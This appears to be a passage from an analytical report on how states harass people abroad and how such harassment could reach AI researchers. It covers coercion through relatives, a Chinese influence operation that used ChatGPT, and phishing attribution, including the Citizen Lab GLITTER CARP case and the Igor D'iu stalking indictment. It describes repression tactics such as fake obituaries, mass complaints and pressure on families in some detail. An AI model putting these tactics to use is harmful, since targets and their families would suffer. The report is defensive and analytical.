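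Nobody in this case is known to have taken the money, so we can only infer what would have happened next. The first task would probably be harmless, such as summarizing published policy. An AI policy analyst who is paid $2,000 for that will find it awkward to refuse a slightly more sensitive question the following month, particularly after starting to rely on the income. The promised confidentiality matters more. If the analyst hasn't told their employer about the work, the client has invoices that could get the analyst fired, even if the analyst has done nothing worse than fail to report the work.

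Most people who receive such an offer can ignore it, and the offer alone is not harassment. It would become harassment if the client repeatedly used the concealed payments to threaten the analyst. The analyst can remove most of this leverage by telling the employer early.

### A Chinese operation against dissidents

The clearest account of fraud used against individuals comes from a single ChatGPT user. OpenAI linked the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". These operations targeted critics of the Chinese Communist Party, mainly dissidents in China and abroad, and also targeted Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. OpenAI named no AI researcher among the targets.

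One report described an attempt to convince people that the dissident Jie Lijian was dead. Operators allegedly made a false obituary and photographs of a gravestone, then posted them in large numbers. Voice of America reported in October 2023 that rumours of his death had spread that August. OpenAI found an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that had posted an obituary on 24 August, but could not tie the account to a specific operation.

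The user also wrote that Chinese operators had once posed as US immigration officials and told a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that speaking out as they had was illegal. Elsewhere, the user quoted a Chinese security official who said operators had forged US county court papers and shown them to a social media platform, hoping it would remove something, but had not completed the attempt. Both accounts rest on the user's word, since neither incident would necessarily have left an online trace that OpenAI could check.

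The user's general picture is probably right, even if some of the individual stories are exaggerated or untrue. The match with the obituary is limited evidence, because anyone could have read about the rumours in 2023 and claimed credit for them later. The campaign against Takaichi is better evidence. The user's report from the end of October 2025 mentioned an unusual Japanese hashtag that an outsider would have been unlikely to know about, and OpenAI found small numbers of accounts using it from that same month. American prosecutors had also accused Chinese police officers in 2023 of using fake accounts to harass dissidents in the United States.

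Some of the other methods relied on getting a third party to punish the target. The operators claimed that they had posted abusive replies to a dissident called Hui Bo, provoked him into arguing and then filed thousands of complaints about what he wrote. When OpenAI checked in November 2025, X had restricted his account, but OpenAI couldn't confirm why. For suspects inside China, the user described officers making false accusations to an employer or a landlord. False accusations to an employer would probably hurt an AI researcher more than abuse on social media, because an AI company may suspend someone's access while it investigates. No public evidence shows that China has tried this on an AI researcher.

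Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained" in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). The user claimed that 300 people in one province worked on them. Yet by the user's own count, fewer than 150 of over 50,000 posts on Western platforms got more than 300 shares or comments. That figure is fairly believable, because people writing to their superiors don't usually understate their success.

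Harassment depends much less than propaganda on reaching a large audience. A false obituary achieves its purpose if it reaches the dissident's friends. The user claimed in reports that some dissidents had posted less or stopped altogether. OpenAI took these claims seriously but could not confirm them.

OpenAI's findings also fit other accounts of attacks on exiles' reputations. *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) describes a faked video and invented allegations about Rushan Abbas, who runs a Uyghur rights group in the United States. Chinese state-linked actors reportedly spread both in 2025. If these accounts are accurate, the attacks were state-directed harassment in the full sense. But the victims were targeted for their politics, so this is evidence about transnational repression and applies only partly to AI staff. It shows that a state has the staff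 and methods for such attacks, but not that it would use them on an engineer whose knowledge it wants.

### Bank and identity fraud

There appears to be no public record of a state using bank or identity fraud specifically to harass an AI researcher. OpenAI's examples from the Chinese operation don't include loans or debts in a dissident's name either. A case could have gone unrecognised, since a bank that refunds stolen money rarely finds out who took it. Ordinary crime is still by far the more likely cause of card fraud.

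The case closest to this section's subject is that of Igor D'iu, a Russian accused of stalking employees of a US defence technology company. Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, reports that prosecutors charged him with identity document fraud as well as interstate stalking and acting as a Russian agent. They also allege that the operation compiled dossiers on employees and their families. Only the fraud charge is relevant here, and it may concern papers for D'iu's own use. Nothing in Martin's account suggests that he used false documents against the employees, for instance by borrowing money in their names.

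Fraud counts as state-directed harassment only if it is part of a series of hostile acts against the researcher, a government is behind it, and it has a purpose beyond profit. Suppose someone takes out four loans in an engineer's name over three months, leaves the money untouched and writes to her employer that she is insolvent. An ordinary thief would have spent the money, so the likely aim is to hurt her. But a former partner or a jealous colleague could also have done this. Payments from an intelligence service to whoever applied for the loans, or messages in which an official asked for the applications, would be evidence that a government was behind the fraud.

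A state that steals from an AI researcher only for money is not harassing her. For example, hackers working for North Korea might empty a researcher's cryptocurrency wallet after a sham job interview simply to get the money. If she then spoke publicly about the theft and the same hackers began running up debts in her name to punish her, that would be harassment.

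## Pressure through relatives

A government that cannot reach a researcher in California may still be able to pressure her by threatening or punishing relatives at home, a practice called coercion by proxy. There is good evidence that governments do this to exiles. For AI researchers, the evidence consists of a few general statements, and there appears to be no public case of officials threatening the family of someone who works on frontier models.

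### From a visit to a request

Officials first need to identify a target's relatives, which is seldom difficult. Adamson and Tsourapas (2020) point out in *At Home and Abroad* that governments can do this by monitoring social media and private messages.

Next, someone visits or calls the family. Jiang Shengda, a Beijing-born artist who leads a small group of Chinese activists in Paris, told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) that his parents rang him a few days before Xi Jinping's visit to Paris in May 2024. They said plainclothes police had been meeting with them for months. The officers turned up at all hours or made the couple meet them in teahouses and private restaurant rooms. His parents hadn't told him earlier because they didn't want him to worry. A target may therefore learn of the pressure long after it began.

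The relative then passes on what the officials want. Jiang was about to address a rally during Xi's visit when his mother phoned. It was the middle of the night in Beijing, and he guessed that police were making her call, so he didn't pick up. He later learned that officers had demanded to meet his father that night. They told his father they could "turn a blind eye" to what Jiang had done before, but that it would be difficult for them if he embarrassed "the big leader" in France.

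Some officials speak to the target themselves. Adamson and Tsourapas describe how Chinese police made a man in Xinjiang phone his brother, a Uyghur factory worker in the Netherlands, and then took over the call. The police told the worker they would take his brother unless he informed on other Uyghurs in the Netherlands.

The police promised Jiang's father only that they would overlook the past if his son complied. Refusal can bring serious harm to a family. When the Egyptian activist Wael Ghonim turned down his embassy's request to "go silent or work with them", the authorities arrested his brother within days. In Tajikistan, police told a journalist's father that he would lose his job as a schoolteacher unless he got her to come home. Other penalties are harder to see. Relatives of dissidents from the United Arab Emirates have found that their applications for jobs or university places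 don't succeed, and officials tell them only by word of mouth that state security is responsible.

Adamson and Tsourapas sort such acts by purpose. The arrest of Ghonim's brother was punishment for something the target had done. North Korea practises deterrence by sending mostly married men with children to work abroad and keeping their families at home, so that the men will not defect. The call to the Netherlands was compellence, a threat meant to make someone act. A government that wanted an AI researcher's knowledge would mainly want to compel her, while one that disliked her policy work might only want to deter her.

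The first sign of pressure on an AI engineer through her relatives could be very slight. Her father might mention on their weekly call that two polite police officers had visited and asked what she was working on and whether she would be home for New Year. A single visit like this, without threats, isn't harassment, but it becomes harassment if the officers keep coming and begin to hint that his pension is at risk. Government direction is easier to establish here than in a phishing case, because the visitors are police rather than hackers whose employer is uncertain. But the engineer has only her father's word for what the officers said, and he may be leaving out the worst of it.

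### Why it works

Most protective measures do nothing against this method. If the engineer changes her passwords or moves house, her father is no safer. The officers also act on their own government's territory, where police in her new country have no authority. Adamson and Tsourapas call the method "low cost" because it violates no other state's sovereignty and attracts little diplomatic or media attention.

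The threat is often implicit, which makes it harder to report and to answer. A target who goes to the local police has only a parent's account of a conversation over tea as evidence. Most of the people ICIJ and its partners interviewed had not reported state threats to the authorities where they lived, because they feared retaliation from China or doubted that anyone could help. Several who did report threats heard nothing more or were told there was no evidence of a crime.

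An AI company employee may also hesitate to tell her employer she is under pressure because she suspects that the people who monitor staff will decide whether she keeps her access. According to Constantin, who cites the Financial Times, Anthropic has hired people with a background in American intelligence to monitor its workforce for "internal risk", which is sensible for such a company.

The method sometimes fails. Jiang gave his speech and told the crowd about the police demands. Ekber Tursun, who leads a Uyghur association in Belgium, broke off contact with his family after security officers visited them, according to The Brussels Times. When suspected Chinese agents later offered him money for information on other Uyghurs, he refused. Breaking off contact prevents officials from passing messages through the family, but it brings heavy guilt and isolation. Officials can still punish the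 family, and the target may never hear about it. Other people give in. Some members of Jiang's group left after police approached their families, and Bui Thanh Hieu, a Vietnamese blogger in Germany, stopped writing because the authorities were harassing his relatives, including his 86-year-old mother.

### The evidence from exiles

The most detailed evidence comes from ICIJ's 2025 investigation, which interviewed 105 people in 23 countries. Half said the harassment had extended to their families at home, and several said it came soon after they joined a protest. Carmen Lau, a former Hong Kong district councillor now in Britain, took part in a London demonstration in February 2025. Two days later, Hong Kong police arrived at her aunt and uncle's home at seven in the morning and held them for questioning for about five hours. Nine days after that, police took another aunt in for questioning.

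ICIJ also had documents and recordings to support its interviews. An 84-slide presentation from a county police bureau in Xinjiang, dated 2013, sets out 18 ways of controlling "key individuals". One is the "emotional influence of kinship", in which officers get parents, children or wives to talk someone out of activism. The slides deal with domestic security, so they don't prove that anyone ordered visits to relatives in order to reach people abroad. But the reporters also obtained secretly recorded interrogations, along with calls and messages between 11 Chinese officers and nine people overseas. In one recording, an officer tells a parent that their child in the United States must stop writing about politics. Otherwise, the officer says, the child won't be able to enter China again, or won't be able to leave after entering.

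China calls such allegations groundless, but the recordings make that hard to believe. The figure of one half warrants more caution because the reporters interviewed people whom China had already targeted and who were willing to talk, not a random sample of Chinese people abroad. People who quietly did what the police asked would have had little reason to speak to a journalist, so the interviews probably make the method look less effective than it is.

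No one has a worldwide count of pressure on families. The best-known figures come from the database of Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors democracy and human rights. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) reports 126 incidents of transnational repression in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014, by at least 54 governments. These figures cover direct, physical incidents such as detentions, assaults and deportations, and exclude police visits to relatives. Freedom House (2021) described coercion by proxy and digital threats as "much more widespread" than the physical cases.

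China accounts for 319 of the incidents, according to NewEurasia's *‘Escalating efforts’*, so other governments committed more than three-quarters of them. Other governments also put pressure on relatives. Between 2016 and 2019, Egypt targeted the families of 29 journalists, media workers and activists living abroad, Adamson and Tsourapas report. Iranian officials took in the father of the journalist Masih Alinejad nine times and told him his daughter was morally corrupt and worked with Israel. He no longer speaks to her. The exiled Turkish journalist Can Dündar said Turkey was treating his wife "like a hostage" by refusing to let her leave.

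All these people were critics of a government, which limits what we can learn about engineers from their experience. China's pursuit of alleged fugitives is a somewhat closer comparison, because most of the targets are accused of corruption or fraud rather than dissent. China launched Operation Fox Hunt in 2014 to bring such people home, and followed it with a larger operation, Sky Net, in 2015. *Chasing Fox Hunt*, by Harth and Chen of the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, finds that the main method was "persuade to return", which combines pressure on the target's family, including collective punishment, with stalking and threats abroad.

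Chinese officials claim well over 12,000 returns from more than 120 countries between 2014 and 2023. That total covers every method, including formal extradition, and the officials had reason to inflate it. Harth and Chen found individual accounts of only 283 returns in Chinese state and party sources. The numbers therefore don't measure how often police used relatives, but the operations do show that China also uses family pressure against people who aren't its political opponents.

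At least four countries, including the United States and Canada, have arrested and convicted people who harassed, stalked or spied on Fox Hunt and Sky Net targets, according to ICIJ's *China relied on extrajudicial means to force thousands of fugitives to repatriate*. These cases involve people who acted abroad. Foreign courts are unlikely to try the officers who visited the parents, because those officers are in China.

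### The evidence about science and AI

Claims that China uses families to obtain technology date back to at least 2019, when Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Chinese spy services were telling parents they would be "in jeopardy" unless their children came back from America with intellectual property. Warner had access to secret intelligence, so his remark carries some weight, but he cited no case that outsiders could check.

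The most specific claim about AI research comes from a 2025 article in a student newspaper, the Stanford Review. *Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford* draws on more than a dozen interviews, most of them anonymous. Unnamed faculty members told the paper that informal collection of sensitive technology was common at Stanford, particularly in AI and robotics. Matthew Turpin, a former China director at the US National Security Council, said on the record that Chinese authorities had encouraged Chinese nationals to hand over information by bringing in their parents and other relatives for a talk with the police.

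Turpin is a serious source, and what he describes matches the methods used on exiles. But he gave no name, date or laboratory, and he may have been speaking about Chinese nationals in general rather than Stanford. Larry Diamond, a Stanford professor who also spoke openly, described students who had praised the Dalai Lama or criticised the Chinese government and then heard that their families could get into trouble. His examples therefore concern speech rather than research.

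Other parts of the article fit poorly with its claim about families. An unnamed China expert told the paper that students respond to requests for information in one of three ways: they hand over the bare minimum, they comply to keep their Chinese government scholarships, or they cooperate fully for their own advantage. The expert's list doesn't include fear for relatives. The article's main court case, a 2020 indictment of a Stanford researcher, is about allegedly concealed military ties and reports sent to a Chinese government body, and involves no threat to anyone's family.

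China Scholarship Council funding may matter more than the Stanford Review article suggests. The article cites a Radio Free Asia report that students with this funding had to sign loyalty pledges and name guarantors, often family members, who would face financial penalties if the student broke the pledge. If that is accurate, some researchers arrive in the United States with relatives who are liable for their conduct before any officer visits.

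The subject came up at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2026, transcribed in *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026). John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, whom hackers had impersonated the previous summer, said that the party exploits family ties in China to make people support its positions, keep quiet or "pass along information". David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the Chinese government uses coercion where it has the most access, which means against Chinese people and Chinese Americans.

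Neither man gave an example of a scientist whose relatives had come under pressure, although the hearing was about economic espionage and AI came up repeatedly. Shedd worked in intelligence for 33 years and may well know of cases he can't discuss. He had also just published a book on Chinese theft of American secrets. His testimony is good evidence that experienced officials believe this happens, but it doesn't show how often.

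Anthropic warned investors that its staff could come under pressure. As Constantin describes it, the warning didn't mention relatives, and "pressure" could equally mean blackmail or a bribe, so the warning adds very little evidence here.

Together, these statements make it likely that Chinese officials have used relatives to get information from some scientists abroad. It is unknown whether they have done this to staff at a frontier AI company. Victims have strong reasons to stay silent, so the lack of public cases is weaker evidence against such pressure than it would be for most crimes, but it is not evidence that the pressure occurs.

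The method may also be less suited to this purpose. A dissident can comply by doing nothing, and the police can check by reading the news, whereas an engineer would have to commit a crime and get past her employer's controls. She could plausibly say she has no access to what the officers want. She might also go to the FBI, which would alert the company to an operation that depended on secrecy. A government may prefer someone it can pay, and reserve threats against families for people it wants to silence or bring home.

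### How many researchers are exposed

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of those at American institutions, 27 per cent had taken their first degrees in China, 31 per cent in the United States, and 11 per cent each in Europe and India. The sample included 100 people of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. By December 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 41 of them at companies.

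That so many stayed is weak evidence that China isn't pressing them very hard, because a government that wants information from inside an American laboratory has good reason to leave its source there.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee, put the Chinese-origin share of top AI researchers in the United States higher, at 38 per cent. He gave no source and seems to have been using a broader idea of origin, because his example was Jensen Huang, the Taiwan-born head of the chip company Nvidia.

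Suppose that 2,000 people in the United States know from experience how to build or secure a frontier model, a guess consistent with a few thousand worldwide. If between 27 and 38 per cent are of Chinese origin, and four in five of those have a parent, sibling, spouse or child in China, then about 430 to 610 people are exposed. Another fifth of the US-based researchers in the 2019 sample earned their first degrees outside the United States, China, Europe and India. If a quarter of that group comes from countries such as Iran, Vietnam or Egypt, and four in five of them also have close family there, that adds about 80 people, for a total of roughly 500 to 700.

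The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The 2,000 and the four in five are assumptions, and conference authors are not the same group as company staff. The country where someone took a first degree is only a proxy for where their family lives. It misses a researcher who emigrated at fifteen and left her grandparents behind, and it wrongly includes one whose parents have joined him abroad. Including academics and policy analysts would add many more people. The estimate counts people a government could reach through relatives, whether or not it has tried.

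### Do family ties make someone a security risk?

The argument for treating relatives abroad as a security risk is that even a loyal employee may give in to coercion. An engineer who loves her adopted country and would never sell a secret might still hand one over to keep her brother out of prison. An employer deciding who gets access to model weights would then have some reason to ask where her brother lives. Shedd's point about access supports this argument, since a government will naturally use the means of pressure it has.

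Jill Tokuda, a Democrat whose great-grandfather the United States interned during the Second World War, replied at the hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that treating ethnicity as a vulnerability creates a "self-imposed blind spot". She cited American intelligence and FBI findings that Chinese services choose recruits mainly for their access and expertise, and said that a significant share of known spies for China were not Chinese. Shedd largely agreed, saying that both points could be right and that former CIA staff of other backgrounds had spied for China.

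The two sides are partly talking about different things. Having close relatives in China does expose a person to pressure through them, but ethnicity is a poor guide to who has such relatives. A third-generation Chinese American may know nobody in China, while a colleague with no Chinese ancestry may have parents-in-law in Shanghai. People without relatives in China can still be targeted through debt, resentment or embarrassing emails, whatever their family background.

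The numbers are also a reason not to exclude people because of family ties. If several hundred researchers are exposed and there is no public case of one giving way, barring them all would remove a large part of the American AI workforce to prevent something that may be very rare. It would also make the remaining cases harder to find. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. People who expect suspicion are less likely to tell a security officer about a strange call from home, and the officer needs to hear about it while the caller's request is still small.

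John Yang, who heads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked the committee to judge people by evidence of their actions and not by ancestry. Yang is a critic of the China Initiative, the Justice Department's abandoned programme against Chinese espionage. His standard is right but incomplete for coercion by proxy, because a researcher whose father has been visited by state agents has done nothing yet but still needs help. Yang also suggested changing immigration law so that researchers could bring their relatives to the United States. That would put some families beyond the foreign state's reach, though many parents would not want to leave, and few researchers could bring all their relatives.

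## How investigators attribute harassment to a state

When police officers visit an engineer's father in Beijing, he knows which government sent them. If the engineer sees the same car outside her house in California three nights in a row, she has much less evidence of who is responsible. To attribute such an incident to a state, investigators have to find out which device or person acted, who directed that person, and whether a state is legally responsible. They can identify the person who acted without learning who directed them.

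Investigators usually establish who acted from records. An email provider knows which internet addresses logged in to a stolen account, a hosting company knows who rented the server behind a fake page, and a car-hire firm has a copy of the driver's licence. The target may have the original message or a photograph of the number plate, but private companies hold most of the other records. Police can usually compel companies in their own country to hand over what they hold.

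Evidence that a state directed harassment consists mainly of messages and payments between the state and a proxy (a contractor, criminal or recruit who acts for the state and lets it deny involvement). The state and the proxy hold this evidence, though an intelligence service may have intercepted some of it. Governments, and occasionally international courts, apply a test in international law to the same evidence to decide whether the state is legally responsible.

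In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), the security scholars Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. The tactical level covers how an attack worked, the operational level covers what kind of attacker could have mounted it, and the strategic level covers who was responsible and why. They argue that attribution is a matter of degree, and that how far investigators get depends on their skill, time and resources and on the political stakes. In a harassment case, for example, an analyst can be nearly certain that one group sent forty emails and still be guessing about who paid for them.

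### From one email to a group

Analysts can seldom learn much from a single phishing email, so they look for similar incidents and treat them as a cluster. They often start with the domain names and servers behind a fake page. Historical records show which other domains once pointed to the same server, and one link can lead to dozens more. Analysts then compare the attackers' tools, such as the code of a fake login page, along with the timing and targets of the attacks.

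Some of these clues are much stronger evidence than others. Thousands of unrelated customers may use the same hosting company, whereas a secret key known to only one operator nearly identifies that operator. Timing is easy to fake. The fake State Department official who deceived Keir Giles wrote during Washington office hours, as a real one would have. Targets are harder to fake because attackers have to go after the people they want, but several governments and many criminals might want an AI researcher's email.

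Clues also have to be independent of one another. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 per cent probability that two attacks have the same author. Shared code that is four times as likely with one author as with two raises the probability to 80 per cent. A shared server that is three times as likely with one author raises it to 92 per cent. But if a criminal supplier rents out the code and the server as a package, the shared server leaves the probability at 80 per cent.

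### What "high confidence" means

Analysts attach a confidence level to an attribution to show how strongly they believe it. In American intelligence usage, high confidence means good information from several sources supports the judgement, though the judgement can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but too thin or uncorroborated to justify high confidence. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary or questionable.

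Confidence in an estimate is different from likelihood. Someone who has tested a coin thousands of times can say with high confidence that it has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. Conversely, an analyst might think a state is probably behind a campaign but have little confidence in that estimate because it rests on one informant.

Security companies have borrowed these words without agreeing on definitions, so one company's "moderate" may be another's "high". Each level also applies only to a particular claim. Google, for example, had low confidence that Giles's attackers were linked to one Russian intelligence group, but that rating did not apply to whether the Russian state backed them. A researcher whose employer mentions a "high-confidence attribution" should ask which claim the analysts are confident about.

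### False clues, shared tools and contractors

Attackers sometimes plant evidence. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and parts of the software matched programs used by North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that someone had copied a hidden block of data from a North Korean program into the Olympic software, where it didn't fit the rest of the code. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

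Such elaborate deception is unusual, and investigators probably go wrong more often by reading too much into a genuine clue. The malware sent to OpenAI staff, for example, was based on public code that many people other than Chinese hackers could also have used.

Contractors make it harder to trace an attack to a client. Citizen Lab describes documents leaked from I-Soon, a Chinese company that sold hacking tools and stolen data to the Ministry of State Security, the army and local police. I-Soon priced data from Vietnam's economy ministry at about $55,000 and access to a Vietnamese traffic police website at $15,000. If investigators proved that I-Soon's staff had broken into a researcher's mailbox, they would still not know which customer, if any, had wanted the mail.

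Attribution is also harder when a state buys stolen data without having ordered the theft. In a US indictment from March 2025, prosecutors allege that some Chinese hackers broke into systems on their own initiative and then sold what they found to the government. If a state bought a researcher's emails this way, what it did with them may be harassment, but the break-in would not be state-directed.

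### A worked case: "Tall Tales"

Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales*, an investigation of attacks on exiles and journalists, shows how far technical evidence can support attribution. It began with Mehmet Tohti, a Uyghur-Canadian activist. In April 2025 he followed a link to what he thought was a documentary and reached a page asking for his Google password. He closed the page, then received a fake Google security alert in traditional Chinese characters, which he doesn't read, and asked Citizen Lab for help.

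Starting from those emails, the investigators found more than a hundred domains that the attackers had used against dozens of people over nine months. The attackers repeatedly used the same servers and invented names. Some domains existed only to record when a target opened an email, and nearly all of these displayed the same Spanish cocktail recipe, copied from a real blog. Citizen Lab named this group GLITTER CARP.

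The investigators also found a second group, SEQUIN CARP. Both it and GLITTER CARP had targeted Scilla Alecci, who coordinated ICIJ's investigation of China's pressure on exiles, so an analyst who looked only at targets might have mistaken them for one group. But GLITTER CARP collected passwords on fake login pages, while SEQUIN CARP tried to get people to approve an app that could read their email. The groups also made different mistakes. GLITTER CARP's emails carried random, mismatched sender names, which suggests automation, whereas SEQUIN CARP's operators confused the personas they were using. When Alecci objected to a link from SEQUIN CARP, the sender tried the same trick again three weeks later.

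Mismatched names in an email to Alecci gave the investigators a lead. The email was signed "Bin Bai", the name of a Chinese court employee accused of embezzlement, but the sender's name appeared as "Hans Witting". The investigators found an X account under the name Hans Witting that followed an account in Bin Bai's name. Its partly hidden email address had the same length and first two letters as the sender's. Citizen Lab concluded with high confidence that the X account was connected to the email. The evidence is persuasive, but it doesn't show where the person behind the account and the email was located.

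Citizen Lab also has high confidence that both groups are affiliated with the Chinese government. Its best evidence is the choice of targets, because few others would be interested in Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists all at once, and in the journalists who write about them. Its argument from language is weaker, because people in Singapore and Malaysia also write simplified Chinese, and any forger posing as a court employee from Beijing would use it. An unfinished web page in simplified Chinese, on a domain GLITTER CARP used to send email, is better evidence because it wasn't used to deceive anyone. The same is true of the Chinese notification service that SEQUIN CARP used to learn when someone had clicked. Reports by the security companies Proofpoint, Trend Micro and Volexity also point to China, but they are only partly independent because they cover some of the same infrastructure.

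Citizen Lab calls the groups "aligned" with China and "affiliated" with its government, and elsewhere says with high confidence that they acted at the government's request. Only the last is a claim that the government directed them. It may well be true, but Citizen Lab inferred it from the targets and from what others have learned about Chinese contractors, and published no contract, payment or order to support it.

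The investigators have only medium confidence that the Chinese state hired private companies to do the work. GLITTER CARP's infrastructure was also used in attacks on Taiwan's semiconductor industry, which suggests a business with several clients. SEQUIN CARP used few techniques, which suggested to the investigators that it had a tighter budget than a government agency would. This second argument isn't strong, because a county police bureau may also have a tight budget.

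### The case against Igor D'iu

A criminal case can supply the messages and payments that technical analysis usually lacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) announced charges against Igor D'iu in November 2026 but did not name the company whose staff he allegedly stalked. According to Meduza's *U.S. charges 25-year-old Russian with spying on Palantir employees* (2026), Reuters and the BBC identified it as Palantir, whose data-analysis software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. No court has tried the charges, which include conspiracy, stalking, document fraud and acting as a Russian agent.

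D'iu is 25 and comes from Kamchatka, in Russia's far east. The Insider's *Russian national arrested in California over surveillance of Palantir employees* (2026) lists earlier jobs in fitness clubs, tattoo parlours and transport. He told his mother he was leaving to work as a security guard. Investigators say someone recruited him on Telegram and he travelled from Turkey to Mexico in June 2026. WDBO's *Russian national accused of spying on employees* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that he asked a Russian-language Facebook group for help crossing the American border.

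In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Wong (2026) dates the alleged conspiracy from 31 July to 8 October. Prosecutors allege that during that time D'iu photographed employees' laptop screens at cafés near the Palo Alto office and posed as a food delivery driver to check who lived at certain addresses. On 3 September he allegedly followed a female employee for nearly 30 miles towards San Francisco and ran a red light as she tried to get away. She called the emergency services and found a police car. A police report described her as distressed.

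The evidence that D'iu was the driver is strong. Police traced him through the driving licence he had used to hire the car, and Martin reports that the company's cameras had recorded the car outside the office on the preceding days. He admitted following the woman but told police he had wanted to ask her on a date. That explanation fits badly with what the FBI says it found later, including searches for employees' home addresses from accounts in his own name and a notebook at his home with ten addresses and profiles of at least three employees.

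It is harder to show who directed him. The main evidence that prosecutors have described is as follows.

| Alleged evidence | How it points to the Russian government | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram contacts gave him instructions and told him he was working for "the Motherland" | He believed he was serving Russia | Anyone can claim to speak for a government |
| Couriers brought him three cash payments of $15,000 | Someone spent heavily with no obvious prospect of profit | Money launderers use the same method of identifying couriers |
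| He carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control from a distance | A technical team wanted data from employees' devices | Criminals and business rivals also want such data |
| His handlers sent profiles listing employees' relatives, careers, "strengths and weaknesses" | Spies use such details to recruit or pressure people | Private investigators compile similar files |
| His handlers had forged identity papers shipped from Kyrgyzstan, and told him to leave California after police contacted him | An organisation was protecting its agent | Criminal networks supply forged papers too |

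These allegations are much more convincing together than separately. Someone apparently spent at least $45,000 and considerable effort studying the staff of a company that was helping Ukraine. If the allegations are accurate, the Russian government is by far the most likely client. The Facebook post is a little odd for a state operation, but it would fit an intelligence service that uses low-paid, expendable recruits and leaves them to manage the journey themselves.

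Officials have described the link to Russia with varying firmness. Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, said in the announcement that D'iu was allegedly "recruited, directed, and funded by the Russian government". The indictment, as quoted in Focal News' *Russian National Indicted for Stalking Silicon Valley Defense Tech Workers* (2026), describes his Telegram contacts as "associated with and/or located within Russia", a phrase that could cover anyone living there. Quinn (2026) reports in *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm* that the alleged recruiters are unidentified. The Associated Press also found it unclear who had given D'iu his tasks.

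To help close this gap, Wong argues from precedent. He writes that Russian intelligence services often use criminals and other "disposable agents", and cites a Mexican citizen who went to Miami in 2020 to find a car's number plate and parking place for someone he believed to be a Russian official. Wong had been an FBI agent for little more than a year, after practising tax and corporate law. His sources on Russian methods include a congressional briefing, a book and a journal article. Russia does recruit this way, but investigators can't use the pattern to tell a Russian officer from someone imitating one. As more people learn that Russia recruits amateurs on Telegram, it becomes easier for others to recruit them in Russia's name.

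Prosecutors have been able to say more in other Russian cases. Their claims are still allegations, but they identify officials or organisations linked to the state. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), which concerns online propaganda, an FBI agent relied on a contractor's notes of strategy meetings with Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior official in the Russian president's administration. The department's *Sealed Indictment* (2026) names an alleged officer of the FSB, Russia's main security agency, and his father, a former intelligence colonel, as leading members of a network that plotted to murder dissidents. A phishing indictment from the department also names an FSB officer and the city where he was based. MCAC's *Justice Department Announces Actions*, a notice from an official centre in Maryland, describes one hacking group as a "state-sanctioned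 project", partly run by an organisation created on the Russian president's orders.

It also hasn't been proved that anyone meant to frighten Palantir's staff. The US attorney called the operation harassment, and the stalking charge requires an intent to injure, harass or intimidate. Yet most of the tasks look like spying. A person photographing screens in a café doesn't want attention, and after the car chase D'iu changed cars, got a new phone number and left the state for several weeks. This suggests that the chase was a mistake rather than an attempt to intimidate. The files on relatives and weaknesses might have been used for recruitment or for later threats. On the published facts, the case looks more like espionage that terrified someone than like state-directed harassment. Evidence that D'iu's handlers wanted employees to know he was following them would change that assessment. Martin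 notes that it is unclear from the filings whether the handlers obtained any of the employees' data.

### When a state is legally responsible

A conviction would establish D'iu's guilt under American law, but Russia's responsibility is a matter of international law. The usual starting point is Article 8 of the articles that the International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Under it, a private person's conduct counts as an act of a state if the person was in fact acting on that state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct, so general sympathy or support does not qualify.

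Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group for the group's acts to count as the state's. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua, merely because it had financed, trained and armed them. It would have needed "effective control" of the particular operations in which the rebels committed the abuses. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It held that "overall control" of an organised military group is enough, meaning that the state helps to plan or coordinate the group's activities as well as paying and equipping it. The International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, and kept to effective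 control.

The looser test would do little to help a harassed researcher anyway, because the judges in the Tadić case confined it to groups organised on military lines. That excludes a hired stalker acting alone and a small hacking company. For a lone individual, the judges required specific instructions from the state to commit the act, or the state's public approval afterwards.

Under this law, Russia's responsibility for D'iu's acts depends on who wrote the Telegram messages. If an FSB officer told him to check an employee's address, that instruction would be enough to make Russia responsible for the check, whatever degree of control it had over him. Its responsibility for the car chase is less certain. Officials say that foreign handlers sent D'iu to follow employees, but press accounts of the case quote no order to pursue this woman through red lights. A tribunal would have to decide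 whether the chase was part of his assignment or went beyond it. If the messages came from a patriotic businessman, Russia would be responsible only if it had instructed or directed him, or had later adopted his conduct as its own.
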